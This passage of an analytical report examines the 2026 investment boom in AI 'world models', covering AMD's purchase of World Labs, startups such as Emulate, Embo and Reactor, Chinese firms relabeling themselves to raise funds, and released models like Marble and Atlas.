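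World Labs and AMI had each raised more than $1 billion. AMD now owns World Labs, so World Labs no longer needs to use the "world model" label to attract investors.

### Why a chipmaker wants a model team

Chip designers have to guess which calculations their customers will want to speed up in a few years, and different AI systems place different demands on a chip. A chatbot can pause for half a second without much harm, but an interactive world running at 24 frames a second has to produce a new frame about every 42 milliseconds, and each frame has to respond to what the user has just done. A chip company can learn about these demands before it settles on a design if it employs the people who build such systems. If it waits for customers to complain, it may learn too late.

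AMD's own explanation is roughly the same. *AMD agrees to buy Fei-Fei Li’s World Labs for $8.2bn in stock* (Dina, 2026) reports that the chipmaker said AI's move into reasoning, robotics, simulation and physical AI puts new demands on computing. AMD expects to learn from World Labs' expertise how customers' workloads on its chips are changing.

AMD is also trying to catch up with Nvidia. Besides chips, Nvidia offers the CUDA software for programming them, the Cosmos world models, the Omniverse and Isaac simulation tools and the GR00T robot models. A developer who uses several of these has good reason to keep buying Nvidia's hardware. AMD has an alternative to CUDA, called ROCm, but fewer models of its own. "AMD can't win just by selling cheaper chips," the Gartner analyst Shrish Pant says in Singal (2026), *AMD agrees to buy World Labs to fill out its AI stack*. Pant thinks buying World Labs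 lets AMD offer customers everything from the hardware to finished models.

A chipmaker can also afford to give models away, because people who download them need chips to run them. World Labs (2026) said on the day of the agreement that the combined group would build "widely accessible open models". If those models run best on AMD's processors, they will help AMD sell processors. Interactive world models would create especially high demand if Odyssey's need for one expensive Nvidia chip per user is typical.

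Robots are another potential market for AMD. Xilinx's programmable chips are common in industrial robots, and AMD has since introduced the Ryzen AI Embedded X100 series, a line of processors designed to withstand high temperatures inside machines. Developers often train a robot's software in a simulated factory or warehouse, which World Labs' models can generate from a few photographs. AMD could therefore sell both the data-center chips used to train the software and the chips that run it inside the robot.

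Li wrote that without a focused hardware effort, AI is "hobbled in efficiency" and, for World Labs' purposes, "remains trapped in the digital world". World Labs said it needed to scale up its work and get closer to the hardware. A startup with $1 billion can buy a lot of computing power, but far less than the frontier labs can.

AMD's reasons for the purchase don't require world models to beat LLMs. The company profits from both, and would benefit from Li's team even if world models remained a specialty for robots and games. Parv Sharma, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, told Singal that physical AI could become one of the next multi-trillion-dollar opportunities, though he described this only as a possibility. The purchase is good evidence that a large company expects demand for these systems to grow, but it gives little support to the claim that the AI industry is moving its research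 away from language models.

### Emulate and the Genie researchers

Jack Parker-Holder, Matthew McGill and Philip Ball founded the British company Emulate in August 2026 after working on Google DeepMind's world-model team. Parker-Holder had been a principal researcher on Genie 3. By 17 September, Emulate was in advanced talks to raise up to $700 million in its seed round, as the Financial Times first reported (Dina, 2026, *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M*). Index Ventures and Lightspeed Venture Partners were to lead the round, with Creandum also taking part.

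The Financial Times put Emulate's pre-money valuation, its value before the new investment, at $3.7 billion. Bloomberg put it at $3 billion. The $700 million difference equals the amount Emulate hoped to raise, so both may have heard about the same deal, with one source including the new money and the other excluding it. They may also have reported on different stages of the negotiations. The Financial Times warned that the two sides had not agreed terms, which could change.

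By early December, neither Emulate nor its prospective investors had announced that the round had closed. The round therefore belongs in the table as evidence of what investors were willing to discuss, and its $700 million should not be counted as money raised.

The founders left Google DeepMind at an unsettled time. Demis Hassabis had moved from chief executive to chairman about six weeks before the talks became public. His move may not have prompted them to leave, since researchers with their record could have raised money at any time in 2026. Google DeepMind kept working on interactive worlds without them and released Genie 4 in October.

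Emulate is weaker evidence for LeBrun's forecast than the size of its fundraising suggests, because its founders had been building world models under that name for years and did not adopt the term to attract investors. But they could now ask for hundreds of millions of dollars within weeks of starting a company. Dina adds that people in the industry consider the field less crowded than LLMs, which may appeal to investors who missed the chance to buy into OpenAI or Anthropic cheaply.

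### Embo and the companies that supply the field

Embo's round looks more like what LeBrun predicted, because the company put the term at the center of its funding announcement. Embo (2026) wrote that "world models unlock a path to general robots" in the 23 November post that introduced the company and its $110 million seed round. Andreessen Horowitz led the round, and Khosla Ventures, DST Global and Nvidia joined it.

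Embo wants to build one model that can control a humanoid robot in places it has never seen. It plans to train the model from scratch to predict internet video, which should teach it how objects behave and how tasks unfold. It will then fine-tune the model on recordings from its own robots and improve it by reinforcement learning. Much of that learning is to take place in scenarios that the model generates, an approach that goes back to Ha and Schmidhuber's experiment with Doom. As happened in that experiment, the robots could learn tricks that work only in the generated scenarios, which Embo will have to prevent.

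Embo argues for this plan on the grounds that a person can show a robot how to repeat a task, but nobody can demonstrate every object and situation it will meet in a home. That is a reasonable case for using a world model. Faisal (2026), in *Ex-DeepMind Duo's Robot-Brain Startup Embo Raises $110 Million Seed*, names the founders as Danijar Hafner and Wilson Yan, both formerly of Google DeepMind. Their work on world models predates the company and includes Dreamer, an agent that learns by practicing inside a learned world model.

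Money has also gone to companies that sell tools or data to world-model developers. Reactor, a San Francisco startup that emerged in May, makes software that runs the models faster and more cheaply, and rents out the computing power they need. "Once the model exists, how do you actually run it?" its chief executive, Alberto Taiuti, asked in Shao (2026), *Nvidia backs startup Reactor as buzz grows for world models*. Taiuti and his co-founder, Bryce Schmidtchen, previously worked on Apple's Vision Pro headset, and Taiuti also co-founded the video-generation company Luma AI.

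Reactor reports projects with Hollywood studios, advertising platforms and streaming services, but it also sees robots as a major market. Developers can spend a lot of time and money modeling objects and arranging scenes for a conventional robot simulation. Taiuti thinks a world model could do some of that work from a written prompt. He argues that Reactor can serve both markets because similar models run on the same software. This makes Reactor's funding hard to interpret, since its investors may be betting on robots, entertainment or general demand for AI computing.

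Worldmodeldata, from Cambridge in England, comes closest to fitting LeBrun's joke literally, since "world model" is most of its name. It turns licensed video-game data into training sets for companies that build world models, so the label accurately describes its customers. Dina (2026) reported in *Worldmodeldata raises £7M to train AI on video games* that the company raised £7 million in July.

The Paris startup Physicl sells something similar under a different label. It builds 3D scenes in which AI developers can recreate the unusual situations that confuse their models, such as odd lighting or an unexpected obstacle. Its customers include World Labs, Meta and Nvidia. Its founder, Alex de Vigan, previously ran Nfinite, which made 3D product images for online retailers and raised $100 million in 2022. Stanciuc (2026), in *Paris start-up Physicl raises $10M to make training data for physical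 AI*, describes Physicl as part of a wave of European startups working on physical AI.

Physicl is a counterexample to LeBrun's forecast. Its founder, de Vigan, had a background in 3D images, moved into a fashionable part of AI, won World Labs as a customer and raised money eight months after the forecast. If every such company had needed the term "world model", Physicl would have been an obvious candidate to use it. Its name suggests that de Vigan thought "physical" would work just as well.

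### Whether investors were paying for the label

In April, David Silver raised $1.1 billion at a $5.1 billion valuation for Ineffable Intelligence, a new company with a different approach. Silver, who had led Google DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, specializes in reinforcement learning and has long argued that machines should learn mainly from their own experience.

Ineffable raised slightly more than AMI had in March, and at a higher valuation. Even if the $5.1 billion included the new money, Ineffable was worth $4 billion without it, compared with AMI's $3.5 billion. Dina groups the two with Emulate as examples of researchers leaving leading laboratories and quickly raising very large sums, but applies the term "world models" only to AMI and Emulate.

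Silver raised $1.1 billion without the world-model label, though he could reasonably have used it. MuZero, one of his best-known later projects, learned to predict the consequences of its moves and used those predictions to plan, which is close to the strict definition of a world model.

Among the companies in the table, the founders' reputation explains the size of the funding rounds better than the "world model" label does. If the label itself attracted money, little-known teams that used it should have done well too, but they did only modestly well. Worldmodeldata raised about $9 million and Reactor $74 million, while the founders of Embo and Emulate, who had well-known research behind them, raised or sought $110 million and $700 million respectively.

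The comparison is rough because it covers only a few companies, and they need different amounts of money. Training a large model from scratch costs far more than preparing data or renting out computing, so Worldmodeldata may have raised all it wanted. The label could also have helped in ways not reflected in the amounts raised, such as getting a founder a first meeting. Shao reported in October that world models were "capturing the tech industry's attention and investment dollars", which gave startups good reason to use the term if it fitted their work.

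Still, the funding only weakly supports LeBrun's forecast. Nearly all of it went to people who were already working on world models before he made it, as he might have expected of careful investors. Investors clearly became more interested in the field during 2026, but they don't seem to have given large sums to companies that had merely changed their description.

### The sums beside spending on language models

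The size of AMD's purchase of World Labs is easier to judge alongside its other contracts. In October 2025 AMD announced that OpenAI would deploy 6 gigawatts of its GPUs, and it expected the agreement to bring in tens of billions of dollars. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. AMD announced another 6-gigawatt agreement, with Meta, on 24 February 2026, six days after World Labs raised its $1 billion. Anthropic later agreed to deploy up to 2 gigawatts, according to AMD.

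Those three agreements allow for up to 14 gigawatts from one supplier, which is not the largest in the market. If "tens of billions" means only $20 billion, the OpenAI agreement alone would be worth more than twice what AMD paid for World Labs and about eight times the total that AMI and all the companies in the table raised in 2026.

The figures are not directly comparable, because OpenAI will pay for its chips over several years, whereas AMD's purchase of World Labs was a single transaction. OpenAI and Meta also make image and video systems, so not every chip will run a language model. But the gap is much too wide for these differences to explain. After AMI's website went live in January, Quartz called world models "a side bet" and noted that the biggest checks were still going to language-model companies. Deals in the following months put more money into world models but did not change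 where the biggest checks went.

### Problems with the figures

Some of the investors are also suppliers. Nvidia invested in AMI, World Labs, Reactor and Embo, all of which work on systems that need a lot of computing. In March, shortly after investing in World Labs, AMD wrote that the company was expanding its use of AMD's Instinct GPUs. Part of such an investment may come back to the investor as sales, so a chipmaker risks less by being optimistic about world models than an investor who profits only if the startup succeeds. Nvidia's four investments are also not four independent judgments that the field will do well.

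Published amounts can also make a market look bigger than it is. Emulate might raise less than the "up to $700 million" reported. Reactor's $74 million combines money raised at different times. The value of AMD's all-stock offer could change with AMD's share price between the agreement and the closing. Founders have little reason to publicize a round that failed or a valuation that fell, so public records overrepresent successes.

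The total for the whole field depends heavily on what is counted. AMI and the companies in the table raised about $2.5 billion in 2026. Including the money Emulate is in talks to raise would bring this to $3.2 billion, and including AMD's purchase of World Labs would bring it to $11.4 billion, though AMD's shares went to World Labs' owners and did not fund any research. Comparing 2026 with 2025 would require totals counted the same way for both years, and no reliable body seems to have published them.

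Even the name of the category varies. For the same acquisition, Deutscher's headline calls World Labs a "world model developer", Oreskovic's calls it a "physical AI startup" and Lilly's refers to "spatial AI". World Labs itself prefers "spatial intelligence". A database search for world-model acquisitions could miss the largest one of the year if it was recorded under another label.

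## Companies that took up the label

The best evidence that companies called themselves world-model companies to raise money comes from China. On 3 August 2026, five weeks before LeBrun's six-month forecast period ended, the Chinese business site Huxiu published *世界是个什么模型？* ("What Kind of Model Is the World?") by Zhang (张, 2026). The article draws on conversations with investors, founders and the financial advisers who bring them together. Zhang reported that about 100 Chinese companies claimed to be working on world models, but a partner at a leading venture capital firm thought that at most three to five startups really were.

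The partner's test was pretraining, the stage in which a new model learns how the physical world behaves from a very large dataset. Zhang estimates that each round costs roughly 100 million yuan ($14 million). A startup can adopt the label for free, but it can't easily hide that it hasn't spent that much on pretraining, because investors can ask how many chips it used, for how long, and where the data came from.

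Pretraining is good evidence of a company's commitment, but a poor test of whether its system is a world model. A startup could pass the partner's test by pretraining an ordinary video generator, which wouldn't meet the strict definition. One that added a robot predictor to somebody else's pretrained model, as Meta did with its own V-JEPA 2, would meet the definition but fail the test. More than three to five companies therefore probably have real world models, but the number would approach 100 only if a great many had built them this second way.

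Zhang also obtained a list of 39 Chinese world-model startups that investors had graded S, A or B. Researchers had founded 20 of them, including all four in the top grade. The list and the figure of 100 evidently use different definitions, and neither has an equivalent from before March. They show that the label was common in China by August, but not how far it had spread since LeBrun spoke.

Nearly all of Zhang's sources are anonymous, and most have money at stake. A partner who says that only a handful of startups are genuine may own shares in one, and an investor who calls the prices absurd may have been outbid. But some sources described foolish behavior by their own profession, which they had little reason to invent. Three months later, Heng Yu (衡宇, 2026), in *资本正在撤离“世界模型”* ("Capital Is Pulling Out of 'World Models'"), heard much the same from investors and startup finance chiefs. Heng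 Yu wrote that in the first half of the year every company was busy proving that it made world models, including companies that had started out doing something else. This closely matches LeBrun's forecast, although Heng Yu interviewed the same kind of people as Zhang, in the same country.

### How the pitches changed

Companies that made 3D scenes, simulation software or metaverse products are the clearest cases of renaming. An investor at a dollar-denominated fund told Zhang that these companies had kept the same core teams, technology and customers, and had changed only the category name in their funding documents. Some projects from 2023 had raised three or four rounds in about six months after adopting the label.

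Zhang's example is a company in Suzhou that planned in 2024 to turn people's uploaded photographs into 3D models. In June 2026, the publicity for its first funding round described it as a "spatial intelligence and world model startup". Zhang does not name the company, so readers cannot compare its old pitch with its new one. The company may also be using the term no more loosely than World Labs, whose first product made motionless 3D scenes.

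Makers of video generators were under pressure from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and investors valued them as suppliers of video tools. In 2026 several presented themselves instead as builders of "general world models". Zhang reports that one leading company then raised about 6.2 billion yuan ($870 million) in three rounds within six months and began the process of listing in Hong Kong.

Some of these companies may have had good reason to change their description. TMTPost's *2026年，“AI新贵们”集体押注世界模型* (2026), an article about AI companies betting on world models, explains that newer techniques were making video generators interactive. A company that adds interactivity has a new product to describe, unlike one that still sells the same fixed clips. Zhang does not report whether the 6.2-billion-yuan company changed its product or only its description.

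The new label helped robotics companies out of a slump. VLAs had been the main type of robot controller in 2024 and 2025, but by 2026 their progress had slowed, and companies that depended on them were struggling to raise money. Zhang writes that world models "almost saved" the field and that nearly every Chinese robotics company now used the term. TMTPost had already reported in June that large sums that would once have gone to robotics in general were going to companies with the world-model label.

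A well-known robotics company in Hangzhou added world models to its pitch in the first half of 2026 and announced that it had raised 5 billion yuan ($700 million) in four funding rounds over three months. According to a professional ratings list that Zhang saw, it had invested very little in world models and had almost no ability to build them. If the list is right, the company is an example of what LeBrun was joking about. But Zhang names neither the company nor the people who drew up the list, who may have judged the company by what it had published rather than by what it was building.

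Zhang found one direct account of the fundraising motive. A financial adviser told the founder of an AI app in Shanghai, who was preparing for a funding round, to borrow the term "world model" or anything else with "model" in it. The adviser asked whether the app's user data could predict something in its own line of business, and whether the founder could call that a predictive model. Zhang does not report whether the founder took the advice. The account is still useful because an app company has no technical reason to use the term, and because advisers see many startups and probably make such suggestions to more than one client.

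### What the companies themselves announced

One investor told Zhang to look up Wujie Dongli, a Beijing robotics company founded in 2025. According to Zhang, the company used the terms "universal brain" and "operational intelligence" to promote its first funding round in November 2025. By June 2026 it was offering a "latent-space world model" and reinforcement learning.

Reports from the time confirm the first half of this. *Boundless Dynamics Raises Over $70 Million to Build a 'Universal Brain'* (zhangxinyue, 2025) covers the November round under one of the company's English names and puts it at about $42 million, which matches the 300 million yuan in Zhang's article.

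Wujie Dongli announced another funding round on 14 February 2026, more than three weeks before LeBrun made his forecast. Xinyue (心月, 2026), in *无界动力完成数亿元天使+轮融资*, reported that the company was still building a "universal brain" but that its main model already had an implicit world model embedded in it. The older "brain" wording was still in use on 26 June, when the company announced more than $200 million in funding. Gasgoo's *ANYVERSE DYNAMICS Closes Over $200 Million Angel Funding Round* (2026), which uses the company's other English name, reported that the money would go toward an "embodied general brain".

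In July, Wujie Dongli (无界动力, 2026) put "world model" and "reinforcement learning" in the headline of its slides for the World Robot Conference and presented them as the means of building the same universal brain and operational intelligence. In February, the company had used "world model" only in the body of an announcement. The move to the headline supports LeBrun to some extent, but it is a smaller change than the one Zhang's source described, and the company was already using the term before the forecast.

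Wujie Dongli also offered some support for its use of the term. Its slides describe one world model that runs on the robot and predicts the results of its movements, and another that simulates situations for training and testing. The slides report an average success rate of 75.2% on RoboCasa GR1 TableTop, a set of simulated household tasks, ahead of a model from Nvidia. The result suggests that the robot's controller works, but it doesn't establish that the world model is the reason. Companies also tend to advertise the benchmarks on which they do best.

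X Square Robot, from Shenzhen, also changed its label, but to a different one. In January, when it announced about $140 million in funding, the company described itself as "a pioneer in general purpose embodied AI" (X Square Robot, 2026), using the usual name in China for AI that controls a robot's body. By the summer it had released a world model called WALL-WM. In *3个月狂吸百亿，世界模型打响2026生死卡位战* (2026), the finance outlet Qingcheng Caijing (青橙财经) remarked that the concept could set X Square apart from AI² Robotics, a local rival that also claimed to be the region's first robotics company worth more than 20 billion yuan.

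X Square Robot therefore had a product that justified the label and a competitive reason to use it. Yet the headline of its 29 June funding announcement refers instead to a "Push for Physical AI Foundation Models". The company may well have talked about world models with investors.

Journalists applied the label to Spirit AI, which also makes robots. Zhang and Xing, *Spirit AI Secures Nearly CNY 2 Billion in Funding*, published around February, quotes co-founder Gao Yang as saying that in pretraining the company was avoiding "the old path of predicting every frame with traditional 'world models'". Five months later, Qingcheng Caijing presented Spirit AI as one of the biggest winners of the world-model boom. Gao, like LeCun, was objecting to predicting every frame, and may not object to other kinds of world model. Even so, Spirit AI should not count as a company that adopted the label to raise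 money.

### Who received the money in China

Zhang reports that Chinese world-model companies raised more than 10 billion yuan (about $1.4 billion) in the first half of 2026. Qingcheng Caijing gives the same figure for only three months. AMI and the American and European companies in the field raised about $2.5 billion in the whole year, so the Chinese sums are large, but they are also very rough. Four companies in Zhang's article raised about 16.7 billion yuan in total in periods of six months or less, so "more than 10 billion" is at best a minimum.

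The table gives the named companies for which figures are available. Some of Zhang's anonymous companies may be among them.

| Company | Main business | Reported funding | Did it take up the label after 9 March? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spirit AI | Robots | 4.5 billion yuan, February to June | No, journalists applied it |
| GigaAI | World models for robots and cars | About 3.5 billion yuan in three months | No, it was one of China's first developers |
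| Shengshu | Video generation | 2.6 billion yuan in two months | Unclear |
| Lightwheel | Simulation data for robots | About 2 billion yuan in six months | Unclear |
| Wujie Dongli | Robots | More than $200 million, announced in June | Partly, it used the term less prominently in February |
| Manifold AI | World models | Nearly 1 billion yuan over six rounds | No sign of a change |
| Physis | World models | More than $100 million, announced in June | No, its founders started it in February to build them |
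| FaceMind | World models | $20 million in 2026 | No, its founder wanted to build them a year earlier |

If the total were exactly 10 billion yuan, Spirit AI would account for nearly half of it. The announced amounts are also unreliable. Zhang was told that Ant Group, the payments company, had invested in one startup at a valuation of 4.5 billion yuan that was publicized as 15 billion. The Hangzhou robotics company's adviser released the announcement before shareholders had signed even the preliminary terms.

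Much of the money went to people who already worked on world models, as it did in America and Europe. Xiao Yiting, a partner at Chentao Capital and one of the few investors Zhang names, backed GigaAI three years earlier. The company's performance was unremarkable for several years, and then its valuation rose to more than 300 times what Chentao had paid. Xiao attributes the rise to early investment in physical AI and warns her own investors not to expect her to repeat it.

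FaceMind's founder, Hongyuan Lu, had a similar experience. After finishing a doctorate, Lu approached investors about a world-model startup, but they wanted apps built on AI agents. Juro Osawa reported in The Information that a year later, "world model" had become a buzz phrase among Chinese startups and venture capitalists were sending Lu friend requests on WeChat. Lu had already co-authored papers on how AI can make sense of virtual spaces, so only the investors' interests had changed. His case is good evidence that the term had become valuable, as LeBrun's forecast assumes, but it is not an example of a company relabeling itself.

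AMI's own funding round probably encouraged companies to adopt the label, which made LeBrun's prediction more likely to come true. Zhang names that round and World Labs' as the two events that established the category in China, where state funds, industrial companies and financial investors all became afraid of missing out.

However, the rush had started before LeBrun spoke. Zhang dates the peak of fundraising to the weeks after the Chinese New Year, which fell on 17 February. Around then, companies that had been pitching "simulation data" or "autonomous driving" rewrote their business plans around world models. LeBrun may have been predicting that a trend already under way in Beijing and Shanghai would spread to every company.

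### New research and new recruits

Some companies changed more than their description. Physis, also called Inverse Matrix, will spend most of its new money on pretraining a general world model and on the computing systems this requires, according to TMTPost's *Physis Raises Over $100 Million in Seed++ Round* (2026). If it does, it would pass the venture partner's test. Lin Junyang, formerly the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen language models, raised $220 million for a company that combines world models with robot control. His move from language models to world models is a real change in research by a senior figure, though not by Alibaba.

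Momenta used the term for a driving system that carmakers were about to install. Its chief executive, Cao Xudong, announced the mass-production debut of the "R7 reinforcement learning world model" at the Beijing motor show in the spring, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Auto China 2026* (2026). Momenta must have begun the engineering long before March, because driving systems take a long time to test, but it could have chosen the name much later.

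Outside China, the robot maker 1X opened a World Model Lab in June. A lab needs researchers and computing power, so opening one is better evidence of a change in priorities than a new slogan. But 1X had been showing a world model for its humanoid robots since 2024, so the lab expanded and named existing work. 1X is therefore not a newcomer by the test set for LeBrun's forecast.

FutureSearch is a stranger case, because it sells forecasts made with AI and has nothing to do with robots, video or 3D scenes. Its article *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs* says that the company "spends its days building world models of a different kind". The phrase is defensible under the broadest definition, since a forecaster does need some model of how the world works, but it also shows how far the term can stretch. The remark was an aside explaining why the author ought to have some sympathy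 for LeCun, not a pitch to investors.

At least one company raised a large sum without the label. In July, Meshy (2026), whose software turns a sentence or a picture into a 3D model, announced nearly $400 million in funding at a valuation of $1.5 billion, the largest round yet for a company devoted to AI 3D. Zhang's sources saw the most renaming in this business, but Meshy described itself as building "foundation models for AI-powered 3D generation" and didn't mention world models. Odyssey, which does call its products world models, had raised less a month earlier at almost the same valuation. Meshy may not have needed the label because people already used its product. Companies with less to show are probably under the most pressure to borrow a fashionable term.

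These cases support LeBrun's forecast much more strongly in China than elsewhere. One reason may be that Chinese investors were investing so quickly, which can give a label more influence. Zhang reports that fundraising which used to take a year or two now took two months, and that in the first two rounds investors looked mainly at the founders' background because nobody expected to be able to judge the technology for three to five years. Another possible reason is that Chinese journalists asked investors about renaming and published the answers, while reporters elsewhere concentrated on the largest deals.

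### How often people used the term

Counting uses of "world model" in earnings calls, funding announcements, news stories or research paper titles before and after March would settle much of this, but nobody seems to have published such a count. It would be imperfect, since a company can mention world models to dismiss them and a news story can repeat the term twenty times. However, it would apply the same method to both periods.

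The closest available evidence on companies' use of the label is a count of investments. Heng Yu reports that the database of the Chinese financial news service Cailian Press recorded five investments in October 2026 in companies working on physical AI or world models, markedly fewer than before. The database is incomplete, and Heng Yu does not give the earlier monthly figures. The count also combines the two labels, so it doesn't show whether companies were dropping one in favor of the other.

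The date of the decline matters more than its size. Heng Yu explains that Chinese startups commonly announce a deal three months after it closes. Most of the deals announced in October would therefore have closed around July, two months before LeBrun's forecast period ended. Similarly, many of the rounds announced in June closed around March, and the companies had pitched investors before he spoke. The wording of a June press release is evidence of how a company wanted to present itself in June, but not of what had persuaded its investors.

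### From "world model" to "physical AI"

Complaints about the term came quickly. On 30 June, TMTPost's *风口上的世界模型，到底是什么？* ("What Exactly Are the World Models Everyone Is Chasing?"), whose reporter had spoken to researchers and robotics founders, reported that any model with some connection to predicting the future was now being called a world model. Companies also started adding adjectives to stand out, and Heng Yu lists physical, spatial, causal and action world models. World Labs tried to clarify the term with a taxonomy in June, but in Heng Yu's view it made little difference.

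On 4 October, TMTPost's *李飞飞不等了* ("Fei-Fei Li Isn't Waiting") called the term overused and cited LeBrun's forecast. It argued that investors often pay for a system that can plan when the product only generates pictures. The article carries a notice that AI generated its content, so it is poor evidence of what anyone in the industry thought. The June article is better evidence because it includes interviews, and it appeared much earlier.

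Heng Yu reports that investors were losing interest by the summer and that the premium companies could once command for the words "world model" was shrinking fast. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July, many startups showed demonstrations that looked new to the public, but investors had already seen dozens like them. Some funds had spent heavily, and one leading dollar fund had used up its whole 2026 AI budget by the end of June.

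Investors then had another reason for caution. The robot maker Unitree went public on 19 August, and its shares reached 1,100 yuan on the first day before falling to about 404 yuan on 15 October. Investors used Unitree, which is not a world-model company, as a guide to what robotics and physical AI companies might be worth. The best-known teams could still raise money, but one investor who spoke to Heng Yu could name only four or five such founders and a robotics company backed by a large technology group.

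The sale of World Labs to AMD unsettled people further, because one of the field's two most famous founders had chosen to join a chipmaker. By October Amazon was also in talks to buy the video startup Decart for about $7 billion. Although the prices were very good, some in China took this as a sign that even the leaders might not last as independent companies.

Zhang reported at the beginning of August that a number of projects were already replacing "world model" with "physical AI" because the first term was becoming worn out. Liqing may be an example. Zhang had included it among the startups that leading investors had picked to represent world models. In October, when it announced several hundred million yuan in funding from Ant Group and others, Yicai's (第一财经) *厘清智能完成数亿元融资，蚂蚁集团连续两轮加码* (2026) described it as a "Physical AI Infra" platform. However, Zhang's article does not show that Liqing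 had ever called itself a world-model company.

"Physical AI" was already in use by June, when O'Brien called it "another tech industry buzzword" and X Square used it in a headline. The label is also easier to justify than "world model". A world model has to predict something, at least under the strict definition, but any company that makes robots, sensors, training data or simulation software can claim to work on physical AI. A startup that called itself a world-model company in March without training a model could switch to "physical AI" in August and describe itself accurately.

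## Models and products released under the name

Outsiders can judge much better whether a company makes world models once they can use one. In 2026 they often got access only weeks or months after the announcement. The table lists the main models from outside the frontier labs, with a dash where no paid use is known.

| Model | Availability | What it produces | Does it take actions into account? | Paying use |
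|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marble (World Labs) | Everyone, since 12 November 2025 | Motionless 3D scenes | No | Monthly subscriptions |
| GWM-1 (Runway) | Introduced December 2025, robotics tools sold to businesses | Video | Yes | Robotics platform |
| Odyssey-2 Pro (Odyssey) | Developers, since January 2026 | Live video | Yes, typed instructions | – |
| Atlas (World Labs) | Selected partners from 1 September, everyone from 12 November | New views of a scene, and its depth | Mainly camera movements | Credits |
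| GWM Worlds 2 (Runway) | Research preview, 3 September | Live video and sound | Yes | – |
| Praxis-1 (Runway) | Early partners in September, open weights on 11 November | Video and robot movements | It outputs them | – |
| Cosmos (Nvidia) | Open weights | Video | Yes, in versions adapted for robots | – |
| GR00T 2 (Nvidia) | Presented 9 November, code planned for December | Video and robot movements | It outputs them | – |
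| Apollo World (Baidu) | Shown 3 November | Simulated traffic and sensor readings | Yes | – |
| CloudRobo-WM1.2 (Huawei Cloud) | Open weights, 16 November | Predicted physical outcomes and robot movements | It outputs them | – |

### World Labs' Marble and Atlas

World Labs (2025) opened Marble to everyone four months before LeBrun's forecast. Users can edit and join the scenes it makes. At launch, the free plan allowed four scenes and the paid plans cost $20, $35 or $95 a month, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). On 21 January 2026, World Labs added an API that lets other companies' software request scenes.

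Robotics companies use Marble's motionless scenes in robot simulations. The simulation company Lightwheel starts with a 360-degree photograph of a real place, which Marble turns into a 3D scene. Lightwheel converts the scene to a standard file format and loads it into Isaac Sim, Nvidia's robot simulator. It then adds objects with physical properties, a robot, a task and rules for scoring, as World Labs describes in a case study.

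World Labs announced Atlas on 1 September, eight days before the six months in LeBrun's forecast ended, and said it had trained the model from scratch on text, images, video and 3D data. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) calls the design a "multimodal autoregressive diffusion transformer".

Like an LLM, Atlas works on a sequence, but the elements are text, images, depth maps and camera poses. A depth map gives the distance to whatever each pixel shows. Every image and depth map has its own camera pose, which records where the camera was and which way it pointed. Atlas is autoregressive, meaning that it generates new elements one at a time, each depending on everything before it. It makes each picture by diffusion, starting from random noise and removing some of it at every step until an image remains. More steps give a better picture but take longer. The network is a transformer, the type used in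 LLMs, so World Labs can reuse methods developed to run LLMs faster.

This design lets one model do several jobs. If the sequence contains a photograph, its pose and a new pose, Atlas generates the view from the new pose. If it contains several photographs of a room, Atlas can output depth maps, which World Labs combines into a 3D scene. Atlas can also produce still images, 360-degree panoramas and up to a minute of 1440p video.

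In one of World Labs' examples, Atlas generated an aerial view from a single ground-level photograph. The garden was accurate, but Atlas made up everything else. A second photograph corrected the cottage beside the garden, though the house to the left was still made up. With a third, the whole scene matched the real place. Made-up detail is useful to a film-maker, but anyone who wants to test a robot in a copy of a particular warehouse would need to supply enough pictures to leave little of it.

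Atlas only partly meets the strict definition of a world model. An action should change the state of the world, but the input Atlas handles best, camera movement, changes only the view. Atlas can generate what a simulated robot's cameras would see as it drives through a reconstructed building, but there too, mainly the viewpoint changes. Unsigned Hacker News comments written on World Labs' behalf describe Atlas as "somewhere between renderer and simulator" and confirm that it does not predict actions for a robot. When another commenter noted that time seemed to stop whenever the camera moved, the reply pointed to clips with moving cars and waves but agreed that motion needed work.

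### Who measured Atlas's results

World Labs ran two comparisons itself and hired outside raters for one of them. The raters watched videos made from the same starting image and judged which model better followed an intended camera path. They preferred Atlas to MiniMax H3 in 75% of votes, to Google's Gemini Omni Flash in 81% and to ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 in 94%.

Atlas received the camera path as exact geometry, while its competitors, which can't take geometry as input, received a description in words. World Labs acknowledges that better prompts might have helped some of them. The result mostly shows that exact camera control works better than asking for a "pan" or a "crane shot". That matters to a director, but the raters did not judge whether the scenes behaved realistically.

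The second comparison is more informative. Each model received a few photographs with their camera poses and had to locate every pixel in 3D. Atlas's average error over seven public datasets was about 2.5% of the true distance, or 10 centimetres for a wall four metres away. The best competing model, a specialist in this task, averaged about 2.9%. Atlas's lead was large on some indoor scenes and negligible on street scenes recorded from a car, and a competitor beat it on one dataset. World Labs reran all the competing models under the same conditions, which makes the comparison fairer, although World Labs chose those conditions.

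SiliconANGLE remarked after the announcement that the real test would come when users could try to replicate these results. Most users had to wait ten weeks, because World Labs at first opened Atlas only to partners it selected. The company released it to everyone on 12 November, after agreeing to join AMD. A real-time version for exploring scenes had appeared a week earlier, according to World Labs' *Research & Insights*.

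The Chinese technology site ifanr tried the public version in *李飞飞最新世界模型正式开放* ("Fei-Fei Li's Latest World Model Officially Opens", 2026). New users get 10,000 free credits, enough for two complete 3D scenes at 5,000 credits each, or 200 frames at 50 credits each from Viewfinder, the tool for exploring a photograph from new angles. Other tools relight a scene or convert it to a mesh for a game engine. World Labs also offers an API and a connection to the 3D program Blender.

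ifanr gave the Chisel tool a childlike drawing of houses, a tree and a winding path. Chisel first made a reference picture. An AI agent then built the scene out of plain gray shapes, checked for objects that floated or passed through each other, and placed the cameras. Atlas supplied the finished look. ifanr's price list shows that the agent runs on Gemini 4 Argon, one of Google's general models, so World Labs' own product uses a language model to decide what to build and a world model to draw it. Few customers will care which of the two does the work, but the combination is hard to square with the idea that world models are about to replace LLMs.

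### From a real robot task to a simulation and back

A week after buying SceniX on 21 July, World Labs published early results from the startup's system, which copies a real robot task into a simulation, trains the robot's controller there and returns the controller to the real robot. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes the process, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Engineers record the robot, its sensors, the surroundings, the objects and some demonstrations of the task.
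2. The system rebuilds all this as an interactive simulation. It has to estimate properties such as weight and friction, and it models a bending cable differently from a rigid box.
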